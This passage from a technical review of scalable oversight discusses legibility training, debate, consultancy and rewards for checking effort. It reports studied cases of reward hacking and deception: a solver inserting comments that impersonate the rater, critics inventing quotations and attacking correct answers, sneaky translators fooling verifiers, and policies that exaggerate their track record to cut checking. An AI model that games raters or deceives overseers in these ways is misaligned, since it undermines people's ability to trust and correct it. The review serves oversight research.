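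The experiments included no study with people. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became more robust. The faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but a shorter translation isn't always easier to check. In one sample problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 calculates 126 for the second day and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version sets out the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful translation before training had included the addition, which is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

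### Whether a translation vouches for the original reasoning

Faithfulness in this system means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The proof may reach that answer by completely different reasoning from the solver's. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects what the model relied on, from valid reasoning, whose steps are sound.

A valid proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. If a solver guesses the greatest common divisor of two numbers and a translator proves the guess correct, that person can still rely on the answer. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers regardless of who wrote the proof or how the solver worked.

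The solver's original reasoning matters more when the check is imperfect. A translator might write a tidy argument for a drug claim that the solver guessed, and a rater who knew about the guess would check the claim more carefully. The original reasoning also matters when the claim is about the solver's own work. If the solver claims in answer B of the ibuprofen example that it found no solid evidence on short courses, a translation can't establish that it searched properly. A log of its searches would be better evidence.

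Models that translate reasoning can also miss errors in it. *VeryTrace* (2026), which converts reasoning into a formal language for checking, warns that a model that sees the original reasoning may overlook mistakes to stay consistent with it. Its method therefore first extracts the facts of the problem in a separate stage.

The translator has the advantage of leaving the solver's working alone. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training the working to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions. A developer can instead train the translator to write readable proofs and still inspect the solver's working for signs of trouble, though that working may be hard to read.

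### How well weaker models follow stronger ones

If legibility always reduced accuracy, the most accurate models would tend to be the hardest to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (March 2026), using 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two weak models, with about one and four billion parameters, increasingly long opening portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded at which lengths the weak models reached the right answer. The strong model's transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy over all these lengths. If a weak model starts answering correctly after 40% of the reasoning and stays correct, the score is about 0.6.

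| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility is too strong. GPT-OSS-120B fits that description and GPT-OSS-20B comes close, but the next two most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third. Transfer utility had a modest correlation of −0.39 with accuracy and a stronger one of +0.68 with length, so models that wrote more tended to be easier to continue from. Some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and legibility may therefore come from concise writing, which developers can change.

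Transfer utility also predicted how well weak models could check mathematics. When a weak model judged whether whole solutions were right, its F1 score on naturally occurring errors was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the claims, which would also be a problem for drug advice. The study had no human readers, and comparing finished models can't show what happens to accuracy when a developer trains for legibility.

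A similar pattern appears in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which used three language models to judge answers from their justifications. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to judge, mainly because the judges had more trouble with those models' wrong answers. This might not be a result of training, since a strong model fails mostly on hard questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

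### Training reasoning that other models can finish

Two methods from February 2026 turn this kind of measurement into a training reward. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, train a speaker whose reasoning several other models, the listeners, can carry to the same conclusion. The trainer cuts the speaker's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listeners of different types continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer, and the speaker earns 1 for every continuation that reaches that answer:

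reward = number of matching answers, out of 3 × 3 = 9

This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The researchers tried adding 3 points for a correct answer, but a wrong answer shared by all nine continuations would still score 9, more than the 8 for a right answer shared by five. In that run, the correctness part of the reward stagnated. Their preferred method, REMUL, uses reinforcement learning to train for agreement, then teaches correctness separately by fine-tuning a small add-on to the model on the final answers alone.

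The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The third column shows how often the model reported that a hint had changed its answer, and the last shows a clarity rating out of 100 from another language model.

| Training | Accuracy | Admitted using the hint | Legibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
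| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Sivakumaran and colleagues stress that REMUL is more accurate than the untrained model, but it is less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone, by 1.0 point on average and 2.6 points on the benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. Its legibility rating rose by 3 points. REMUL did worse with less varied listeners. With a single random listener, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on both benchmarks tested, and with three copies of the speaker's own model, most of the gain in admitted hints disappeared. The listeners were about as capable as the speaker, so the results provide little evidence about weaker readers.

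In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) avoided the loss of accuracy with a small change to the reward. A frozen three-billion-parameter model continues a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning from a random point, and the larger model earns an additional reward only if the continuation reaches the *correct* answer. This reward had ten times the weight of the one for the larger model's own answer. Accuracy was still slightly higher than with ordinary training on correctness, at 77.0% against 76.2% on a standard mathematics test and 92.0% against 89.4% on school mathematics. Lee and colleagues did not test whether people or weak models could check the results more easily.

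In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) let a frozen weak model take over at random points while a stronger model was solving a problem, and rewarded the stronger model when the joint solution was right. Within 20 updates, the stronger model's use of a notation the weak model didn't know fell from 99% to 0%. The paper compares the stronger model's accuracy only with the weak model's, so this experiment can't measure any accuracy the stronger model lost by becoming more legible.

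Jiao and colleagues measured this loss in a four-billion-parameter model, using an earlier version of the same model as its partner. The tandem-trained model solved 54.9% of competition problems at least once in four attempts, against 55.6% with ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. When the model and its partner took turns writing steps, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo performance, compared with 94.3% for the ordinarily trained one. Its wording was also more predictable to the partner. A direct penalty for drifting from the partner, at the stronger of two settings, cut solo performance to 50.2%, so the loss in accuracy depended on how the researchers pursued compatibility. Stopping ordinary training early also made the wording more predictable, but solo performance fell to 53.1%.

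### When the tax is real

Much of the accuracy loss in the 2024 study looks avoidable. In other experiments, the loss was close to zero when a model had to help a partner reach the right answer, and about a point when agreement and correctness had separate training stages. It was larger when a single reward made the two goals compete or kept the model close to its earlier wording. But all these experiments used mathematics or reasoning questions with known answers, and they measured legibility by what other models could continue, predict or rate, not by having people look for errors as the 2024 study did.

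The legibility tax is harder to avoid when a right answer has no proof that the checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. A translator can't supply reasons that nobody can put into words. It could still pass on the right answer, so accuracy wouldn't fall, but the verifier would have to reject the answer or accept it on trust. Similarly, when the self-proving model of Amit and colleagues learned without intermediate steps, it often couldn't prove answers that it got right. Comparing accuracies would miss this loss. A better measure would be the share of questions for which a system gives a correct answer that the verifier accepts, at a fixed rate of false acceptance.

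## Rewarding an assistant when the rater reaches the right verdict

A translator makes an answer easier to check by rewriting it. A developer can instead leave the answer unchanged and train a second model, the assistant, to help the rater judge it. The assistant might find the passage in a trial report that shows whether a claim is true, write a critique or argue for a verdict. The rater then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the assistant earns more reward the closer this estimate is to the gold label.

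### The reward formula

Let *v* be the rater's final probability that the answer is right, and let *Y* be 1 if the gold label is "right" and 0 if it is "wrong". With the Brier score, the assistant earns

reward = 1 − (*Y* − *v*)²

Another option is the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the true label. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so, as with a policy's scored confidence, the average score is highest only when the rater's probability that the answer is right equals *q*, the true chance that it is. The assistant is scored on the rater's forecast, so it does best by bringing the rater to its own belief. If it is 70% sure of a claim, its expected score is highest when the rater ends at 0.7. With the simpler reward 1 − |*Y* − *v*|, its average would be 0.3 + 0.4*v*, and it would do best by pushing the rater to complete certainty.

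Training on approval gives the author of an answer a reward of *v*, whether or not the answer is correct. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models compete for the rater's verdict. If one writes the answer and the other criticises it, the author receives *v* and the critic receives 1 − *v*. The table applies all three rewards to answer A's fifth claim, that a short course of ibuprofen is safe.

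| Rater's final probability that the claim is supported | Author, rewarded for approval | Critic, rewarded for winning | Assistant, if the claim is unsupported | Assistant, if the claim is supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The critic is rewarded for lowering the rater's confidence even when the claim is sound, whereas the assistant is rewarded only for moving the rater towards the truth. However, the developer needs a gold label to calculate the assistant's reward.

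Adding a small reward for approval gives the assistant a reason to push the rater's probability above its own. If the developer adds 0.2 × *v* to the formula, an assistant that is 70% sure does best when the rater ends at 0.8. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse a related case, in which an agent's probability report earns an accuracy score and also determines whether its proposal wins approval. They prove that whenever perfect screening is possible, the approval rule with the greatest overall benefit gives the agent a reason to misreport. A simple cut-off can still sort the proposals as well as if the approver knew the agent's true beliefs.

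### Training on the verdict

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a reward of this kind. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Two small networks stood in for human readers during training.

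The model learned to state how sure it was of each claim, for example by giving a detail with 75% confidence. Readers' probabilities matched the truth much better than with a model trained on correctness alone, and their answers were at least as accurate. Tests with people on trivia questions confirmed this. But Band and colleagues had told the readers to ignore anything they already knew, so the readers learned how far to trust the text without checking it, and a confident mistake would have misled them.

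*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. A fixed model solved mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a critic using gold labels. In one version, the critic earned reward for judging the solutions correctly itself, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when a weaker, frozen rater reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rater's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the rater may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. An assistant that can tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore still struggle to lead a weaker rater to the right verdict.

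Their main experiment compared approval with debate, neither of which used gold labels. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with approval and 74.7% with debate, compared with 77.3% when training rewarded correct final answers. With approval, accuracy then fell as the solver learned to hack the rater by inserting comments that impersonated the rater or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

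The critic in the debate still learned some bad habits. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Against a weakened rater, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacking earned more reward. In a similar experiment reported in *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the rater. A reward for correct verdicts would remove the incentive to attack sound answers, but not the incentive to use whatever persuasion works.

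### Steering the rater or enabling a check

Suppose two assistants know that answer A's fifth claim is unsupported. One shows the rater the sentence in the trial report that describes the participants as healthy adults taking no other medicine. The other writes that any competent pharmacist would reject the claim at once and that accepting it would endanger patients. If the rater gives 0.1 in both cases, both assistants earn 0.99, because the reward depends only on *v* and *Y*.

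The difference appears when the assistant is wrong. If the first assistant mistakenly thinks the claim is sound and quotes the same sentence, the rater can see that the participants don't match the patient, but if the second assistant presses just as hard for accepting the claim, the rater has nothing to check. The shares of correct verdicts in the table are invented.

| | Assistant that applies pressure | Assistant that enables a check |
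|---|---|---|
| When the assistant is right | 98% | 90% |
| When the assistant is wrong | 2% | 80% |
| Overall, if it is right 95% of the time | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| Overall, if it is right 70% of the time | 69.2% | 87.0% |
| Overall, if it is right half the time | 50.0% | 85.0% |

Pressure gives higher overall accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 91% of the time. The reward can therefore favour pressure most strongly in very capable assistants, whose mistakes are also the hardest for a rater to catch unaided. The first two rows correspond roughly to completeness and soundness, and a developer needs to measure both.

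Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an extreme hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the rater always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on school mathematics questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore give accurate verdicts on these questions, although nobody would be overseeing the model.

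Their alternative is to compare how far the rater believes a model arguing for the true answer with how far it believes one arguing for the false answer:

agent score difference = log(belief in a truthful model) − log(belief in a lying model)

If the rater's belief is 0.8 for the truthful model's answer and 0.6 for the lying model's, the difference in log belief is 0.29. For OpenTrust it is 0. If we treat the acceptance rates in the table above as beliefs, the difference is 0 for pressure and 1.50 for the assistant that enables a check. When the difference is 0, a model rewarded for persuading gains nothing by telling the truth. A reward based on gold labels hides this weakness during training, but the weakness matters once the labels run out.

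Sudhir and colleagues tried several methods on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the rater. They used a Brier version of the measure, for which the largest possible difference is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and a rater with no help scored 1.24. A rater that could question a single adviser scored 0.28 to 0.37, so questioning the adviser made it worse at separating truth from falsehood.

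If a developer tried to fix this by telling the assistant to argue for the wrong answer in half the training examples, the assistant would probably learn to disregard the instruction. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their solver to give convincing wrong answers, it soon ignored the prompt and solved the problems, because right answers scored better. An assistant rewarded when the rater reaches the right verdict would likewise gain by arguing badly for a wrong answer. Realistic opposition requires a role that is rewarded for misleading the rater, like the sneaky prover in Kirchner's game.

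### Advisers who are right and advisers who are wrong

Early experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Raters in some of these experiments were far too trusting. In one, the AI rater believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a better-calibrated rater and used reinforcement-style training to make debaters more persuasive. According to the talk, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

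In these tests the rater couldn't see the story under debate, so some of the benefit may have come from the passages the debaters revealed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found more mixed results when the rater could see everything.

Outperforming a consultant that is assigned the wrong answer half the time may also show little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. The 2024 paper therefore included open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer. This gives a better estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, but the rater rarely has to resist a wrong answer if the model usually chooses the right one. Assigned consultancy tests this much more often, and its results are most useful when researchers report accuracy separately for consultants assigned right and wrong answers.

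*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures needed for this. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The raters first recorded a verdict and their confidence, then spent three rounds either questioning one GPT-4o consultant or following a debate between two GPT-4o models, and then gave a final verdict. The study collected 448 sessions of each kind.

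| Help | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant arguing for the right verdict | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong verdict | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The last two rows pool the groups in Rahman's results by whether the consultant was right. A right consultant won over an extra 22.0% of raters, and a wrong one won over an extra 23.5%. Consultants moved raters about equally far toward right and wrong verdicts, as one would expect from steering. If raters reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would produce more correct verdicts than debate did. A developer looking only at average accuracy would then choose the consultant, although nearly two thirds of raters accepted its wrong verdicts.

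People's confidence was also better calibrated after debate. The average squared error of their stated confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Debate's accuracy advantage was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that AI raters commit to their own answer before using the one they have to judge. Rahman's raters did something similar, but it gave them limited protection. Of the people who were right at first and then faced a consultant who argued against them, only 49.3% kept the right verdict.

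### Whether raters and critics do their own checking

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how AI raters use the help they get. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and each argued for its position. A weaker model, acting as the rater, then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the rater could see the task and the solution in full.

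The metric for verdicts was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts, so a rater that accepts everything scores badly. Another model, Claude Opus, reviewed a sample of the correct verdicts and recorded whether the rater had checked anything itself.

| Proposer and critic | Rater | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Rater checked, no critic | Rater checked, with critic |
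|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly because raters accepted fewer wrong solutions. A simpler prompt raised the score without a critic, which reduced the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the rater at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the rater checked much less once it had a critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

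One problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program accepted any total from *n* upwards. Without a critic, the rater approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the rater worked through an example that neither model had used and rejected the program.

In the other case, the program failed only when the input was 0, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss rater replied with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for 0, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

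Critics also failed to check. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases in which a critic wrongly agreed with the proposer, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing. On a logic puzzle, for example, it would confirm that the solution followed the rule the proposer had inferred, without testing whether the rule was right. Agreement of this kind can add confidence without adding evidence. When critics reached the correct verdict, they nearly always worked it out from scratch.

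Critics of programs also invented faults, typically by tracing the code incorrectly. They objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases, whereas critics of the logic puzzles made false objections in less than 2%.

The successful raters may not have been checking the critic. On those three pairings, the rater's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the rater simply copied the critic's verdict. The reviews suggest it did not, but they came from a single model, and no person checked them. The experiment also covered only five pairings and involved no training.

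Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that can be tested, such as an input that makes a program fail. An automated check could run the program on that input, much as an exact-match check confirms a quotation. Part of the reward would then depend on the evidence instead of the verdict, so a critic would no longer earn as much by pressuring the rater as by giving a good counterexample.

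### When there are no gold labels

A developer needs gold labels for only a random sample of the questions. The assistant's average reward is still highest when the rater ends at *q*, just as with scored confidence. But fewer labels make the training signal weaker, and the labels have to be right.

Reliable labels for the right verdict are hard to get, even for programs. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with automatic tests, and flagged faults in 57% of the tasks. One task described a range of dates that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but its test required nine. In an earlier experiment with the original tests, raters judged programs that had failed the tests. They accepted 30% after seeing the program alone and 90% after hearing a debate. Elasky and colleagues traced this mainly to faulty tests and task descriptions. An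 assistant rewarded for matching faulty labels would lose reward for correctly explaining why a program was right, and gain it by predicting the test's mistake.

A gold label for the final answer can also miss gaps in the reasoning. In a mathematics pilot, a proposer reached the right number but left a key step unproved, and the critic did not flag it. A reward based on the final answer would score that exchange as a success.

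Many questions that need human raters have no gold label, so researchers hope that good habits learned on labelled questions will carry over. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a similar plan for training the rater on questions whose answers the experimenters know. Band and colleagues found some evidence of transfer. Their model trained on trivia but also gave well-calibrated text on biomedical questions and in short biographies, a task it had never trained on. However, all of those tests had known answers, because the researchers needed them to measure calibration.

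There is also reason to expect bad habits to carry over. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their problems, the solver trained on correctness did much worse on new problems, while the one trained on the rater's approval declined less. They conclude that learning to convince a rater generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a rater makes similar mistakes on every question. If so, an assistant that has learned to apply pressure on labelled questions would probably keep doing it on unlabelled ones, where it gets no penalty for being wrong. One test would be to hide the labels for a whole subject during training, then measure raters' verdicts on that subject with assistants arguing for both right and wrong answers.

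## Charging answers for the effort needed to check them

An assistant rewarded for the rater's correct verdict earns the same whether the rater needed a minute or an hour. A designer can count that effort by pricing it and subtracting the cost:

reward = verdict − *c* × effort

The verdict term is 1 if the rater agrees with the gold label and 0 otherwise. Effort can be measured in minutes, pages opened, tokens read or tool calls, and *c* is the penalty per unit. The penalty reduces the reward of the model that wrote the answer, so the model gains by putting the decisive sentence beside the claim.

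Suppose a policy can answer a question at length, with full evidence, or briefly.

| Answer | Checking time | Correct verdicts | Reward at 0.01 per minute | Reward at 0.02 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 minutes | 95% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Short | 2 minutes | 85% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The two answers score the same when the penalty for checking time is 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125 per minute. The long answer scores higher at smaller penalties, and the short answer scores higher at larger ones.

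### Setting the price

A penalty of 0.01 per minute treats 100 minutes of checking as being as bad as one wrong verdict. The penalty should therefore be 1 divided by the time lost to a wrong verdict, in minutes. The two answers tie when that loss is 80 minutes. If a wrong verdict about a drug takes ten hours to correct, the penalty is 0.0017 and the long answer wins by 0.93 to 0.85.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same calculation to judge whether AI saves time, dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate. In one experiment, management consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if each wrong answer led to less than about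 47 minutes of lost time.

The rater and the developer may value errors differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against personal gains and losses, while the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the effort. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a unit of effort is equivalent to losing 1/14 of the value of success for the worker and 0.3/26 for the employer, about a sixth as much. If raters and developers differed in the same way, a penalty for checking effort based on raters' own choices would be about six times too large for the developer.

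A single penalty for checking effort also can't suit every question. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market for AI answers in which sellers verify more when a larger share of users has a lot to lose from errors. A training run that applied the same penalty to trivia and medical questions would lead to too little checking of the medical answers.

### The economics of costly verification

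Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied how two parties share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome. For example, a firm knows its profit, but an investor has to pay for an audit to learn it. Under the best fixed rule, the firm pays a set sum without an audit unless it reports low profits, in which case it is audited and pays less. It has no reason to falsely report low profits, because the audit would expose the lie. This explains why bonds pay a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt, and why insurers don't examine losses below the deductible. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can do better than the fixed rule.

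A designer could copy this structure by giving every answer a modest default score and checking only those submitted for a higher one. But Townsend's audits always reveal the truth, while a rater can miss an error and has to decide how long to keep looking.

Lijo models that decision with a formula from search theory. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *q* the share of answers with an error, *L* the cost of missing an error and *R* the cost of repairing one, with costs in minutes. A rater who wants to minimise total time should check for

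κ × ln(*q* / *q*†) minutes, where *q*† = κ / (*L* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. When *q* is above *q*†, the share of answers with a missed error is *q*†, however accurate the model is. The table uses *L* = 600 and *R* = 10.

| Change | Checking time per answer | Answers with a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 10% of answers wrong, κ = 5 | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
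| Halve the model's errors | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| Halve the time to find an error | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% |

When a model is more accurate, the rater responds by checking less, which saves time but lets just as many errors through. Making errors quicker to find saves more time and halves the number missed. This is the best theoretical argument for penalizing answers that take more effort to check, although it assumes that raters know the error rate and choose their checking time well.

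### When people check at all

Real raters often don't check answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze.

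In small and medium mazes, seeing the path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, where checking an answer without the path was hard work, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit was smaller when the path was harder to follow, for example when it came as a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

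Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, listed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies of AI explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations produced no clear gain of this kind in the other 24. Most explanations showed which factors had influenced the AI, which doesn't show whether its answer is right.

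These findings complicate the use of time as a measure of effort. A rater may take only one minute on an answer because the evidence is clear, or because checking looks so laborious that the rater gives up. Subtracting checking time from the reward favors the answer in both cases.

This can happen to programmers who review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

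| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others in AI research repositories, by a median of 8.1 points, but that the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

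### A judge that pays for extra checks

The closest implemented system, *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), penalizes the checker for checking effort. It trains a judge for agents that operate a computer. After an agent has tried a task, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation, the judge looks at recent screenshots. It can then give a verdict immediately or send a second model, the probe, to inspect the computer for up to two rounds. The judge's reward depends on whether it used the probe.

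| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge would be right with probability *q*₀ from the screenshots and *q*₁ after probing, probing pays when

*q*₁ > 1.7 × *q*₀ − 0.4

A probe that would make the judge 95% reliable is therefore worth using if the judge is less than about 79% reliable from the screenshots alone. The schedule does more than penalize effort, because it also reduces the penalty for errors after probing. A judge that can only guess earns 0.15 on average without the probe and 0.20 with it, even if the probe finds nothing useful.

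The trained judge, with four billion parameters, agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The much larger GPT-5.4, prompted with examples, agreed 68.7% of the time, and its probes used about twice as many tokens. The main ablations varied the training stage, the probing budget and the size of the probe, but not the reward for probing, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in tokens came from charging for effort.

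Wang and Lu's team then trained an agent on the judge's verdicts, and its success rate rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. The agent received the same reward whether or not the judge had needed the probe, so it had no incentive to make its work easy to check.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) also assigns a cost to each check, but for a system that drafts answers until one passes an expensive test. If each draft's chance of passing were known, the system should test a draft only when that chance exceeds the cost of one test divided by the lowest achievable total cost. The practical version works without these probabilities, but on programming problems its cost was still 5.5 times lower than that of the cheapest fixed plan with the same success rate. The saving comes from choosing which drafts to test, since the model that writes them doesn't change.

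No published experiment seems to have trained a general answering model on the time people take to check its answers. Kirchner and colleagues gave their contractors 45 seconds per solution and measured their speed, but did not include speed in the prover's reward. One obstacle is the number of answers to check. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that using web searches to check 32,768 answers at each of 300 training steps would cost about $344,000, at $35 per thousand searches. People spending two minutes on each of those 9.8 million answers would need about 328,000 hours. A developer would have to time people on a small sample and train a model to predict the checking times for the rest.

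### Ways to game the charge

The simplest way to avoid the penalty for checking effort is to leave out the evidence. Suppose a policy is right 85% of the time and gives no sources, and the rater gives up after a minute and accepts every answer. The rater's verdicts are then also right 85% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, the reward is 0.83, higher than for either answer in the first table, although the rater has checked nothing.

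A falsely simple answer gives the rater something easy to check that doesn't settle the question. For example, Answer A could quote the ibuprofen trial's result but leave out who took part. That would be quicker to check than the full evidence because it omits the reason for doubt.

A policy can also reduce the time a rater spends checking by sounding reliable. In an experiment by Lijo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. When told the true error rate, it missed no errors. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Telling it to treat claims about the track record as unverified barely helped.

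False reassurance saved 21.6 minutes of checking and lowered the accuracy part of the reward by 0.225. With a penalty of 0.01 per minute, it would slightly reduce the total reward, gaining 0.216 and losing 0.225. With a penalty of 0.02, it would gain 0.432 and increase the total. The penalty that favoured the short answer would also favour a policy that exaggerated its own record.

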